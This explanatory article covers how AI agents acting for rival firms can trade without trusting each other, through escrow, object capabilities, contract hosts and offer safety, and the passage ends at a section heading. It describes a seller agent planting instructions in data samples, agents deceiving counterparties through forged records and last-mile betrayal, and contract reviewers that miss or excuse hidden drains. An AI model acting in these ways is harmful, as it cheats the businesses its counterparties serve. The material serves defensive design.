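# How AI agents for rival principals can trade safely without trusting each other

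## What can go wrong when rival agents trade?

An AI agent is a program that plans a task and carries it out in steps, using software tools its owner provides. Most now run on large language models. People and companies use agents to buy, sell and negotiate. In January 2026, for example, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete purchases, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). Sometimes the seller uses an agent as well, and then two programs settle a deal between parties whose interests conflict. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), cites a figure of over $3 million in trades between agents on one platform, Virtuals, without escrow or verification. The figure is unaudited and comes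 from people who were proposing an escrow standard, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

Strangers have long relied on banks, courts and reputation to trade with each other. Computer scientists and economists have added rules of exchange that make cheating impossible or unprofitable, so neither side has to depend on the other's honesty.

### A trade between two agents

Suppose a small firm that plans delivery routes needs records of past delivery times, and a larger competitor owns a good set. The small firm buys through agent A, and the competitor sells through agent B, which runs on a stronger model. B offers the dataset for $2,000 and follow-up work for another $1,000, in which B would correct errors in the records and supply updates for three months. For the two together, the small firm would pay up to $4,000 and the competitor would accept anything above $2,000, but neither knows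 the other's limit.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. Here the principals are the two companies. The *counterparty* is the other side of the trade, including both the agent and its principal. The small firm's counterparty is B and the competitor it acts for.

A trade between rival agents can fail in five ways: one side does not deliver, the goods are bad, the terms are bad, someone manipulates an agent, or the place of exchange breaks down.

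The simplest problem is non-delivery. If A pays first, B may send nothing, and if B sends the file first, A may never pay. *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a proposal for guaranteeing agents' work financially, describes the first case. A user who prepays an agent risks non-delivery, and a user who also gives the agent money to trade with risks losing that too. The second case is worse for data than for ordinary goods, because returning a file does not remove the copies. Reid and colleagues note that once data have passed from one organisation to another, the sender cannot reverse the transfer on its own.

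Even if B delivers, the goods may be bad. B might send some genuine records and make up the rest. The follow-up work is even harder to check, because an agent can claim to have finished a job when it hasn't. An honest misunderstanding can do the same damage. If the two agents interpret a field called "deadline" differently, each can act correctly on its own interpretation and the small firm can still end up with data it cannot use.

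An agent can also agree to bad terms. Suppose B gets A to agree to $3,900. Both sides deliver what they promised, but the small firm gains $100 from the deal while the competitor gains $1,900. Agents can make poor deals even without an adversary. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) recounts how a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. It also describes a subtler risk, which is that an agent's maker may have an arrangement with a seller. The agent might then buy an item for $450 when another shop has it for $425, and the user would never learn of the cheaper offer.

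Besides bargaining hard, B can manipulate A itself. A has to read what B sends, including offers, documentation and sample rows, and a language model does not reliably separate data from instructions. B can exploit this through *prompt injection*, for example by planting an instruction in a data sample for A to reveal its $4,000 limit or approve the payment at once. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 such attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

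Finally, the money and the file have to pass through an intermediary, such as a marketplace, a payment program or a shared server. A flaw there can freeze the payment or let B withdraw it without delivering. Some marketplaces appoint a third agent to judge whether the work meets the agreed terms, and Mao and colleagues point out that an attacker can then target that agent.

### The basic tools

A *trusted third party* is anyone or anything that both sides rely on to follow agreed rules. A bank is one, and in this broad sense so is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The two sides may trust it only for a limited purpose. In *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013), for example, the traders Alice and Bob trust a bank "with their money but with nothing else".

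In *escrow*, a third party holds one or both sides' assets until agreed conditions determine who receives them. A could deposit $2,000 with an escrow service, which would pay B if the dataset arrived by Friday and refund the small firm otherwise.

In an *atomic exchange*, either both transfers happen or neither does. Miller and colleagues give the example of swapping $10 for seven shares when neither trader is willing to risk losing an asset if the other fails to deliver. A and B could in principle swap the money for the dataset this way, but not for the three months of updates, because those do not exist yet at the time of the exchange.

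The standard account of smart contracts is Szabo's *Smart Contracts* (1997), which proposed building contractual clauses, such as those on collateral, into hardware and software so that breach is expensive for whoever commits it. Szabo calls the vending machine a "primitive ancestor" of the idea. Anyone with coins can use it, it dispenses goods and change at the displayed price, and a lockbox protects the contents. Szabo's second example is a car bought on credit, with a digital lock that responds to the owner's key. If the owner misses payments for a set period, control of the key passes to the bank. Once the owner makes the final payment, the bank permanently loses access. The programmer has to foresee exceptions; Szabo notes that the lock should not disable the car while it is doing 75 on the freeway. Miller and colleagues use the term for programs whose behaviour enforces the terms of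 an agreement, and they add that such programs do not replace legal contracts.

Szabo's condition for the vending machine was that the till should hold less than it would cost to break in. That cost depends on the attacker as well as on the machine's defenses. A counterparty that finds software flaws cheaply can profit from attacking a contract that was safe against everyone else, so an escrow program that can safely hold $3,000 between two weak agents may be unsafe for the same amount when B is one of the parties.

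An *object capability* is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. Agoric, a smart contract company, defines it almost the same way and adds that the holder can transfer it. A system with an access list checks who is asking, whereas a capability works for whoever holds it. The small firm could give A a reference to a purse containing $3,000 and no reference to its main account. A could still spend the $3,000 badly, but it could not reach the rest of the firm's money, whatever B persuaded it to try.

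### Three ways to be more capable

A stronger model can help B bargain, deceive, and break software. When bargaining, B may infer A's limit from the pattern of A's offers, or spot a habit in A's negotiating and exploit it. Experiments suggest that more capable agents get better deals. B may deceive A with forged records, false claims about finished work, or planted instructions. It may also deceive A by building up trust over many trades and defecting when the stakes are highest, which Reid and colleagues call last-mile betrayal. Or B may find a bug in the escrow program or in the tools A uses.

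A pattern that stops one of these failures may not stop the others. An atomic exchange prevents B from taking the money without sending the file, but it will complete the swap whether the price is $3,000 or $3,900 and whether the dataset is real or forged. A posted price that neither agent can change removes the haggling but doesn't prevent forgery. An inspector might catch the forgery, unless B fools the inspector too. All of these measures run on software, and a serious enough flaw in that software could defeat all of them.

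### Why courts and reputation protect less

Human traders face most of these hazards and trade anyway, partly because those who cheat risk a lawsuit or a bad reputation. Both threats are weaker against an AI agent.

Nobody can sue a program, and Xu (2026) adds in *The Agent Economy* that nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine one either. The law of agency can make human agents, but not software agents, personally liable for exceeding their authority. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a person whose principal authorises $100 for postage spends $150 and may have to pay the $50 difference.

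Losses are harder to recover when trades are fast and small. Two agents can agree and settle before any person looks, while Reid and colleagues note that recourse runs at "human or legal speed". Xu expects agents to perform millions of small tasks a day, each worth a fraction of a cent, far less than a card processor's minimum fee of about $0.30. An agent that skims a tenth of a cent from each of a million trades collects $1,000, but no single victim loses enough to justify complaining or hiring a lawyer.

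Reputation would fill the gap if a bad name stuck. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice of an agent that can abandon its identity and start again under a new one. Stripped to its outline, cheating pays when

G > (V − V₀) + κ

where G is the one-time gain from cheating, V the value of the future business that the present identity will attract, V₀ the value of starting over in the damaged or fresh position, and κ the direct cost of getting back into the market. Suppose B's good name is worth $20,000 in future profit, a new identity would soon be worth $18,500, and re-entry costs $500. Cheating then costs B's side $2,000, and a prepayment of $3,000 is worth stealing. If customers could connect the new identity to the old one, so that starting over was worth nothing, the same theft would cost more than $20,000.

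In this model, a good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also attracts larger trades, so the agent can steal more at once. Gatta and colleagues therefore consider a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The deposit adds to the right-hand side of the inequality, but it also makes honest work more expensive.

An agent that can easily change its name can escape a bad reputation. Friedman and Resnick studied this problem among people on the early internet in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1998). They found that a good deal of cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly for a while, because this makes a new identity less valuable. They also proved that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members meet at random, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. Treating newcomers badly also hurts honest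 ones, such as a small firm's first agent. An entry fee would allow others to trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out those who expect to earn little.

New identities are even easier to create with software. Security researchers cited by Reid and colleagues traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 human principals, an average of nearly ninety agents each. A principal with that many identities can also use some of them to vouch for others.

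### Suing the principal

Xu's argument is strongest when nobody is behind the agent, but here the small firm can sue the company behind B.

American law gives this reply considerable support. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, programs can form contracts for their users. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) treats this as well settled, while Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says "probably". The Massachusetts version, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, directly covers the case of A and B, since it lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Deborah DeMott, the Reporter for the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, regards an AI agent as a tool that its user deploys, not as an agent in the legal sense. On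 this view, which Mik endorses in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), the tool's ability to operate independently makes no legal difference.

A company will also find it harder to blame its software. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes a California statute that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability. The federal law on electronic signatures protects contracts made by programs only where the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and courts have room to decide when it is.

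So the small firm can credibly threaten to sue, at least when the other side is a known company with money, in a country whose courts the small firm can use, and the sum justifies the expense, which $3,000 barely does. The small firm also has to know who B's principal is, which B may not disclose, and prove what happened even though half of the records are on the competitor's computers.

The small firm is answerable for A under the same rule that makes the competitor answerable for B. If A accepts $3,900, or a clause that lets the competitor stop the updates whenever it likes, the contract may well bind the small firm even though nobody there read it. The firm could argue that A exceeded its authority or that B deceived it, but few American court decisions so far deal explicitly with AI agents, and it is hard to predict whether such an argument would succeed when both negotiators were programs.

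## How does an escrow exchange swap two assets so that neither side can cheat?

Miller and colleagues wrote an escrow program in 42 lines of JavaScript, 20 for the money and 22 for the exchange. In their example, it swaps Alice's $10 for Bob's seven shares.

### The mint and the purse

An object capability is a reference that works for whoever holds it, so it works poorly as money. If Alice paid Bob by sending him a reference, she would still have her own copy, and either of them could use it. Bob has been paid only when nobody else can spend the money. In this design, a bank therefore keeps the balances, and a reference only gives access to one.

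For each currency, the bank has a *mint*, the only object that can create new units. When Alice opens an account with $100, the bank uses the mint to make a *purse*, an object on the bank's computer with a balance of 100, and sends Alice a reference to it. Anyone who holds a reference to a purse can take money out of it, so Alice never gives out the reference to her main purse. She can make as many new, empty purses from it as she likes.

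Suppose first that Alice wants to buy something from Bob for $10. She makes an empty purse, moves $10 into it from her main purse, and sends Bob a reference to it with her order. Bob can't tell what he has received. It could be a purse in another currency, an empty purse, or an object Alice wrote that always reports a balance of $10. Even if the purse is genuine and holds $10, Alice still has her own reference to it and could empty it a moment later.

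Bob therefore doesn't inspect the purse at all. He calls the deposit function of his own purse, which he knows is genuine because he got it from the bank, and gives Alice's purse as the source. In outline, the bank's program then does the following:

```
deposit(amount, source), called on Bob's purse:
    fail unless amount is a whole number, zero or more
    fail unless source is in the bank's table for this currency
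    fail unless source holds at least that amount
    subtract amount from source
    add amount to Bob's purse
    confirm to Bob
```

The bank catches a forged purse by looking up the object's identity in the table, without running any code that Alice may have put inside it. The bank completes every check before it changes either balance, so a failed deposit leaves both purses as they were. Once the confirmation arrives, the $10 is in a purse that only Bob controls, and he can safely release the goods.

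The pattern is still in use. Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint*, part of a current programming library, implements it as a classic example of object capabilities. Agoric's more elaborate version permanently ties each brand of asset to one mint and one issuer.

So far only Bob is safe. Alice has paid and is waiting for him to deliver.

### Ten dollars for seven shares

The exchange also removes Alice's risk. It has five parties: Alice, Bob, the bank that issues the dollars, a stock issuer that issues the shares, and an escrow agent. The escrow agent is an ordinary program on a third party's computer, not an AI agent. The stock issuer needs no new code because it can run the same mint with shares as its units.

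Alice makes two new purses, one with exactly $10 and an empty one to receive the shares. She sends the escrow agent references to both, along with the number of shares she expects and a signal she can use to cancel. Bob does the same, with seven shares in one purse and an empty purse for the money. Each trader tells the escrow agent only how much they want to receive. If Bob entered $12 instead of $10, the transfer would fail, because Alice's purse doesn't hold that much.

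The exchange consists of two transfers and one decision:

```
transfer(source, destination, amount):
    check that source and destination have the same issuer
    make an empty escrow purse at that issuer
    when the decision arrives:
        if it is "go ahead", move amount from escrow to destination
        if it is "call off", move amount from escrow back to source
    move amount from source into escrow
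    report whether that worked

exchange:
    start transfer(Alice's money, Bob's money purse, $10)
    start transfer(Bob's stock, Alice's stock purse, 7 shares)
    decision = whichever happens first:
        both transfers report success     -> go ahead
        either transfer reports failure   -> call off
        Alice or Bob cancels              -> call off
```

In the first phase, the $10 and the seven shares move into new escrow purses. Neither trader has a reference to these purses, so neither can take the deposited assets back or spend them elsewhere. If both deposits succeed, the escrow agent decides to go ahead, and in the second phase it pays the money to Bob and the shares to Alice. If Bob has only five shares, his deposit fails and Alice's $10 goes back to her. The agent's decision is final and applies to both transfers, so the agent never pays out one asset while refunding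 the other.

Database engineers call this two-phase commit. Every participant first makes sure it can finish, and then a coordinator tells them all either to finish or to undo. Miller and colleagues added the option to cancel.

The payout or refund is supposed to follow "promptly", meaning once the machines involved are running and can reach each other. The design assumes a platform that restores a program after a crash and delivers each message exactly once and in order, though part of that platform did not exist yet in 2013. On such a platform, a crash only causes a delay, but the delay has no upper limit. If the escrow agent's computer never came back, the money and the shares would stay in escrow. Cancelling wouldn't help, because the cancel signal goes to the same computer.

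### Fake purses

The first two lines of the transfer are the hardest to get right. The escrow agent has no account at either issuer and knows nothing about either one in advance. To get an escrow purse for dollars, it has to start from a purse that Alice or Bob supplied, and either purse could be fake.

Suppose the escrow agent creates the escrow purse for the money from Alice's purse, which is a fake she wrote herself. Her code returns a second fake, which confirms any deposit without receiving anything. The escrow agent tries to move $10 into it, gets the confirmation, sees that Bob's real shares have arrived in the other escrow purse, and completes the trade. Alice receives seven shares without paying. If the escrow agent starts from Bob's purse instead and that one is fake, it passes Alice's genuine purse to Bob's code as the source of a deposit. Anyone with a reference to a purse can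 withdraw from it, so Bob's code takes the $10.

Miller and colleagues solve this by having the escrow agent compare the two purses. All purses of one currency at one bank share a single function for making new purses, and each holds the same object, not a copy. The agent fetches this function from Alice's purse and from Bob's, and continues only if the two are identical. If they differ, either somebody is cheating or the traders never agreed on a currency, and the agent calls off the trade without needing to know which.

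Alice might try to pass the comparison by attaching the bank's real function, taken from her main purse, to a fake purse. The two functions would match, but the escrow agent would use that function to make its escrow purse, which would therefore be a real purse at the real bank. The deposit from Alice's fake would then fail because the fake isn't in the bank's table.

*Swapsies on the Internet* (Drossopoulou, Noble and Miller, 2015) examines the same problem in a simplified exchange, where steps happen one after another and the network never fails. Its first draft of the program makes the escrow purse from the seller's money purse without any comparison. A malicious seller's purse can then empty the buyer's purse and report that the deposit failed. The program cancels the trade, leaving the buyer with neither money nor goods. A buyer who had set aside a purse containing only the price would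 still lose the price. Adding a function that returns whether an object is trustworthy would not help, because a dishonest object would also return "yes".

Their repair uses trial deposits of zero. If such a deposit into a genuine purse succeeds, the source purse must also be genuine, because the bank found it in its table. If deposits succeed in both directions, the two purses are either both genuine or both fake.

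The trial is risky because a fake purse that receives a reference to the buyer's purse can empty it, even if the deposit is supposed to be zero. The program therefore makes an empty escrow purse from the seller's purse and tries to deposit zero from that into the buyer's, rather than testing the two traders' purses directly against each other. If the seller's purse is fake, the escrow purse is fake too, so the buyer's genuine purse rejects the deposit and the program stops before any of the seller's code has had access to the buyer's money. If the buyer's purse is fake, it gets access only to an empty escrow purse.

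### A cancellation that looks like success

The second attack uses the right to cancel. In the JavaScript code, the escrow agent waits for *promises*, which are placeholders for results that will arrive later. A promise settles when it is either fulfilled with a value or rejected with a reason. The escrow agent acts on whichever promise settles first, and goes ahead if that promise was fulfilled.

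Alice controls her own cancellation promise, so she can either fulfil or reject it. If the code entered that promise directly in the race, she could hold back her $10, wait until Bob's shares were probably in escrow, and then fulfil the promise. The race would end in "go ahead", Alice would get the shares, and the program would try to pay Bob from an empty escrow purse.

A two-line function prevents this by turning a cancellation promise into a rejection, whether the promise is fulfilled or rejected. The function's output enters the race in place of the original promise, so only two successful deposits can produce "go ahead". A trader acting alone can therefore stop the exchange but not complete it.

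### Waiting, and the option contract of 2000

The code sets no deadline, which a trader could exploit. Bob could give the escrow agent a promise of a stock purse instead of the purse itself, then delay fulfilling it. Alice's $10 stays in escrow while he watches the share price. If the price of seven shares falls to $6, he supplies the purse and sells them to her for $10. If it rises to $15, he cancels. Alice has given him a free put option, which is the right to sell at a fixed price without the duty to do so. She can cancel at any time, but she has to remember to do it, so an AI agent in her position should set its own time limit.

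The work behind the escrow exchange started with a contract for an option, which people normally pay for. In *Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000), Miller, Morningstar and Frantz programmed a covered call, which gives the buyer the right to purchase an asset at a fixed price before a deadline from a seller who already holds it. Their contract coordinated five parties who did not trust each other.

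They wrote it as ordinary objects to make new contracts cheaper to create. Until then, they argued, every new kind of contract between suspicious parties had in effect needed a new cryptographic protocol, and those are too hard and expensive to design when people want an unlimited variety of contracts. They compared the problem to circuit design, where an engineer can build a large circuit from logic gates without thinking about the voltages inside each gate. Similarly, someone using their system, E, could describe a contract as objects that hold references to other objects, and E would automatically turn the description into a cryptographic protocol. Drossopoulou and colleagues note that the mints and purses of the escrow exchange also come from this paper.

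Agoric's *Covered Call* describes a present-day version using two made-up currencies. Alice puts three moola in escrow, names a price of seven simoleans and sets a deadline. In return she gets an invitation, and whoever holds it can buy the moola at that price until the deadline. The invitation is itself an asset that a contract can hold in escrow, so Alice can send it to Bob, who can use it or sell it. Here the deadline is part of the offer, so the parties have agreed on the length of the wait.

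### Who has to trust whom

Alice and Bob have to trust the two issuers to keep honest balances and the escrow agent to run the code as written. The issuers and the escrow agent don't have to trust each other, and no one has to trust Alice or Bob.

A dishonest issuer could do great damage, since anyone with access to a mint can create new money. A dishonest escrow agent could keep both assets. But Alice gave the agent only the purses she made for this trade, so it could steal her $10 and the shares she was due to receive, but not the $90 left in her main purse. A trader who handed over a main purse would risk everything in it.

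The escrow agent can establish only that Alice and Bob accept the same issuer. It can't tell whether the issuer is honest or whether its money is worth anything, a question Miller and colleagues call meaningless from the agent's position. Alice and Bob have to judge the issuer themselves, which can be hard even when nobody is cheating. For example, the economist Darrell Duffie argues in *Tokenized Finance and The Perimeter of Central Banking* (2026) that stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value in ordinary money, are unsuitable for settling the very largest financial trades.

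Because of this limit, the exchange can report success even when some participants are untrustworthy. This was the main surprise in the 2015 analysis by Drossopoulou and colleagues, who had expected to prove the opposite. They found that no escrow program could rule it out. If both purses for the goods are fakes of the same make, each accepts deposits from the other, and the program cannot detect the problem. The result also surprised Miller, who had helped write the original exchange.

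They could show a more modest guarantee that is still useful to an honest trader. If Alice's money purse and stock purse are both genuine, a report of success means the swap took place, and a report of failure means it did not and her purses are in no more danger than before. The argument that the simplified code meets its specification was done by hand and takes 16 pages. *Reasoning about Risk and Trust in an Open World* develops a formal logic for such arguments and applies it to the same exchange.

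Each of the five parties could be honest or dishonest, which makes 32 combinations. Miller and colleagues consider only misbehaviour by Alice or Bob, so their results cover only the four combinations in which both issuers and the escrow agent are honest. They say a full analysis should consider all 32. For example, the escrow agent could secretly work for Bob, and the code's only protection for Alice would be the $10 limit on what she put in. Alice and Bob also need a way to know that the agent is running the code they agreed on, which is the job of a contract host.

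### What this does against a stronger agent

Once agents A and B have both handed over their purses, B's skill at persuasion no longer helps it, because no message from B can change the decision. B can't pass off a fake purse as a real one or get paid just by claiming to have delivered. If A's purse holds only the agreed sum, B also can't raise the price at the last moment. The exchange therefore partly removes one of B's three possible advantages, by stopping deception about whether the transfers happened.

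B can still deceive A earlier, when they choose the issuers. Suppose B proposes trading in units from an issuer it secretly runs. If A makes its receiving purse from a purse the small firm gave it, the exchange cancels the trade because B's units come from a different issuer. But if A accepts a receiving purse from B, perhaps because B's instructions describe this as normal setup, the two purses match and A pays real dollars for worthless units. The small firm can prevent this by giving A a purse at each approved issuer and never letting A accept one from a counterparty.

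The dataset that A wants is harder to trade this way than shares. Purses hold units that are exclusive and interchangeable, and a file that B can copy is neither. Somebody would have to issue a right to the data, such as a download licence, which the exchange would swap for the money. If the competitor issues the licences, A depends on the competitor to honour them, which is the dependence the escrow was supposed to remove. A storage company that already holds the file would be a better issuer. Even then, the exchange guarantees only that A receives one licence. As with any atomic exchange, the records may still be forged and the price may still be bad.

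This code's main strength against a counterparty that is good at finding software flaws is that it is short. A person can read its 42 lines in one sitting, and a small program is easier to prove correct than a large one. Still, a formal analysis showed that one of its designers was mistaken about what it guaranteed. The same analysis found a gap that Drossopoulou and colleagues could not close with their specification. They imagine a "gullible" object that has access to a third party's purse and will pay money from it into any compatible purse it is shown. A dishonest trader's purse could pass the empty escrow purse to that object, and the third party would lose money in a trade it had no part in. An AI agent that holds its principal's purse and pays whoever sends it a convincing request would be such an object.

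## Who runs the contract, and how does each agent know what it has joined?

The escrow exchange works only if somebody honest runs it. A company could run that one program as a business, because many traders need plain swaps. But the small firm and its competitor want a less common deal, for a dataset now and three months of updates. They can write a program for it, but they are unlikely to find a neutral company that specialises in running it.

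Miller and colleagues solve this with a *contract host*, a mutually trusted machine that runs whatever contract code the parties have agreed on. The parties have to agree on four things:

- the issuer of each asset
- the source code of the contract
- who plays which side
- the host

The host doesn't need to know anything about shares or delivery records, so two firms that trust it can use it for a contract nobody has written before.

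### Setup and play

The host's program is 37 lines long and has two functions, *setup* and *play*. Suppose Bob wants to trade with Alice. He sends the contract's source code to setup, and each of them then joins through play:

```
setup(code), called by Bob:
    load the code in confinement
    make one token for each side of the contract
    record which code and which side each token belongs to
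    return the tokens to Bob

play(token, expected code, expected side, assets):
    fail if the token is unknown or already used
    fail unless the expected code is identical to the recorded code
    fail unless the expected side is the recorded side
    delete the token
    hold the assets until every side has joined
    run the contract and report the outcome
```

A token is an empty object that nobody can forge. Bob keeps one token and sends the other to Alice with his invitation. "Assets" here means references to purses, as in the escrow exchange.

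Bob could submit any code, so the host runs it in *confinement*. The code can use JavaScript's harmless built-in functions and a library for handling promises. It can't reach the host's files, the network or other people's contracts, and it can affect the outside world only through the objects that the players pass to it. In HackerNoon's *Exploring JavaScript and Smart Contracts with Agoric CEO Dean Tribble* (2022), Tribble describes a later version of the technique and says Salesforce uses it in its app marketplace.

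Confinement protects the host and its other customers. It does nothing for Alice if she joins a dishonest contract and gives it her purse.

### Why Alice can't rely on the invitation

Bob started the contract, so Alice can find it only through him. If he sent her a direct reference to it, she might be able to confirm that the object is on a host she trusts, but that host also runs contracts Bob wrote to rob people. He could show her the 22 lines of the escrow exchange but run a copy with one line changed to send him both assets.

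The checks in play prevent this. Alice reads and accepts the code Bob sent her, then includes its text in her request. The host compares that text with the code that is actually loaded, and the request fails if even one character differs. If it fails, her assets never reach the contract, and the error message contains the real code.

She also names her side because the two sides of a contract can have very different duties. For example, Bob could send Alice an accurate copy of an option contract but include the token for the seller's side instead of the buyer's.

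Bob received both tokens at setup and may have kept a copy of Alice's. If he uses it first, her request fails and she loses nothing. Once she has used it, his copy no longer works. If he never joins, Alice can empty the purse she offered, because she still has a reference to it and the contract hasn't started.

Alice has to find the host without relying on Bob, though, because the link in his invitation could lead to a fake host that confirms whatever he likes. An AI agent should therefore get its reference to the host from its principal, as it should with its purses. Even an honest host confirms only that the running code is the code Alice read, and she may have misunderstood it.

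### Zoe and offer safety

Under the 2013 design, a trader who misreads the code can lose everything in the purses she hands over. Zoe, a later host built by Agoric, holds the deposits and makes the payments itself, so the contract never receives the assets. The contract only determines who should receive what and sends Zoe instructions. In *Offer Safety*, Sills (2019) credits the idea of keeping the assets from the contract to Miller and Dean Tribble, both by then at Agoric.

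Agoric's *Zoe Overview* describes an invitation that Zoe destroys after use. The invited party queries Zoe to find which *installation*, or stored copy of a contract's code, the invitation belongs to. The party can then compare that installation with one it already knows, or download the code and read it.

Each participant also gives Zoe a short proposal stating what it gives and what it wants. *Offer safety* means that a participant receives at least what it asked for or gets its whole deposit back, even if the contract code is faulty or hostile. Let gᵢ be what participant i gives, wᵢ what it wants and pᵢ what it would receive. Zoe accepts an instruction only if, for every participant,

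pᵢ ≥ wᵢ or pᵢ ≥ gᵢ

comparing each kind of asset separately. Zoe also checks that the total amount of each asset stays the same, so the contract can't create assets, destroy them or promise the same one to two people.

Suppose A deposits $2,000 and wants one licence to download the dataset. B deposits the licence and wants $2,000. B's side wrote the contract, which could send Zoe any of these instructions:

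| A receives | B receives | Zoe's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 licence | $2,000 | Accepts, since both get what they wanted |
| $2,000 | 1 licence | Accepts, since both get a full refund |
| nothing | $2,000 and 1 licence | Rejects |
| $1,500 | $500 and 1 licence | Rejects, since A gets neither the licence nor a full refund |
| 1 licence and $100 | $1,900 | Rejects, since B gets neither $2,000 nor the licence |

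In the fourth row, the contract might label the $500 a cancellation fee in one clause among a thousand lines of code. A doesn't need to find that clause, because Zoe checks the result against A's proposal.

An agent also needs to know when its deposit can be released. Agoric's second guarantee, *payout liveness*, means that once an offer ends, Zoe pays out promptly no matter what the contract does. Agoric's *How Zoe Ensures You Won't Leave Empty Handed* lists three exit arrangements: a participant can leave at any time, have the offer end automatically at a deadline, or give up the right to leave. A contract may require a long commitment, which makes sense for someone selling an option. But if A gives up its right to leave a contract that B wrote, A's $2,000 could stay locked up for as long as B's code keeps the offer open.

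### What offer safety leaves out

The rule treats A's deposit as the most A is willing to pay. Suppose A bids for the licence in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A deposits its full $4,000 limit, and the next bid is $2,500. An honest contract would charge $2,500 and return $1,500, but a dishonest one could charge the whole $4,000. Zoe would allow this because A gets the licence it wanted. Sills similarly cautions that an auction contract could still choose the wrong winner.

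The three months of updates are harder to protect. If A deposits $3,000 and asks only for the licence, the contract can take all $3,000 as soon as it delivers the licence. If A makes a separate $1,000 offer for the updates but can't express them as an asset, it might leave the "want" part empty. Agoric's documentation page *Offer Safety* explains that an empty want counts as satisfied, so the contract could keep the $1,000 and give A nothing.

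Like the escrow exchange, offer safety depends on honest issuers. *Limited Risk from Bad Issuers*, a page on Agoric's developer wiki, notes that the guarantee still holds for offers that don't involve a dishonest issuer's assets.

The same page describes a trader, Fred, who buys an option through one contract and later uses it in another, without fully understanding either. Suppose the option costs $100 and is supposed to let him buy a share for $50. Offer safety limits his loss in each trade but can't make the whole plan worthwhile. If the option turns out to be useless, he can't lose the $50 without getting the share, but he has wasted the $100. In the wiki's version, the two contracts run on separate copies of Zoe, so Fred depends on both copies, on the issuers of all three assets and on the blockchains they run on.

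Agoric's blockchain still seems to be running, since Polkachu's *Prop 119* announced an upgrade for about 27 July 2026. But a reply in the 2025 forum thread *Proposal to Switch Agoric Gas Token to BLD from IST* says the project is "not expecting developers to come and build on Agoric at this time". The company is concentrating on its own application, Ymax, which Agoric's *2025/2026 Roadmap Update posted* describes as a tool for managing money across several blockchains. Two firms that wanted a host like Zoe today might need to have one built.

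### When the rival writes the contract

A contract host makes custom deals possible, but someone has to draft them. If B is better at writing code than A, it will probably offer to do so. B can then send A exactly the code that will run, pass every check in use, and still cheat A through a clause that A doesn't understand.

One defence is for A to accept only contracts from a library its principal has approved. A checks that the installation is in the library and rejects the contract if it isn't, so B's drafting skill no longer matters. A still has to check the details B filled in, such as the price, the issuers and the deadline. In Zoe, the contract's code can attach a description of the trade to the invitation, so A should check the installation before it relies on the description.

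The drawback is that a library holds only standard contracts. A and B could get around this by splitting their deal into standard swaps. The small firm would pay $2,000 for the dataset licence and then about $333 a month for a licence to each month's updates. If the competitor stopped supplying updates after the first month, the small firm would miss two updates but would not have paid for them.

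Alternatively, A can rely on a guarantee that someone enforces outside the contract. Zoe provides one, and it helps a weaker agent because A is protected by a two-line proposal it wrote itself. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a more general system, in which both sides sign a formal contract and a third party they trust runs a gatekeeper program called an Airlock. Before each action, the agent has to supply a proof that the contract allows it, and the Airlock checks the proof. The check doesn't depend on how the agent reasons, so the guarantee also covers malicious agents. For example, the Airlock could hold a payment until the agent proved that it had finished the work, then release it without further approval from the client.

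This can protect more than a swap, but the formal contract is longer than a Zoe proposal, and B may draft it. The Airlock will enforce a bad clause as strictly as a good one, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. The paper also develops the system only for one agent under one contract.

The small firm could also pay a third party to have an AI model review B's code, but the best evidence on this is discouraging. Schefold (2026), in *The Deception Delta*, gave 22 models 13 specially written contracts, nine of which had a disguised way for a privileged party to drain the money. The models caught 41% of the drains in undisguised control contracts, but only 21% of the disguised ones. They caught only 2% to 4% of the drains with the hardest disguises. Only five models, from two providers, caught more than half. Some models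 described the hidden mechanism correctly and then dismissed it as harmless, which could reassure a client more than a review that missed it.

A's reviewer would have an easier task than those models, which saw only compiled code, had one attempt and couldn't use tools. A host like Zoe lets participants read the source. Schefold cites a study by Thornton in which misleading comments in source code hardly affected reviewers across 9,366 trials. But B could do more than write misleading comments. Schefold developed the contracts by testing them on one model and changing whatever had exposed them, and B could do the same with any reviewer it can access.

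Using several reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. Three independent models that each caught 21% of disguised drains would together catch about 51%, since 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51. But in Schefold's tests the hardest disguises fooled nearly all the models, so the real gain would be smaller. *The End of Code Review* (2026) also warns that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw that models in its own family tend to write. If B runs on the same family as the reviewer, the reviewer may miss both B's mistakes and its tricks. The paper recommends using different models and training them to say when they don't know.

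Specialised detectors have limits too. *Detecting Malicious Intents in Smart Contracts with Pre-trained Programming Language Models* (2025) presents one that recognises ten kinds of malicious intent, but it needs the source code and can't point to the lines responsible.

If model review finds a problem, that is therefore a good reason to reject a contract, but a clean review is a weak reason to accept one. An approved library and an outside guarantee are safer for A because neither requires it to outsmart B. If neither covers a deal, A should refer it to a person at the small firm. Reid and colleagues recommend human approval for high-value or irreversible transactions. They also recommend a named arbitrator and a cancellation period, so that the parties can contest or undo an exploited agreement.

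### Who could be the host?

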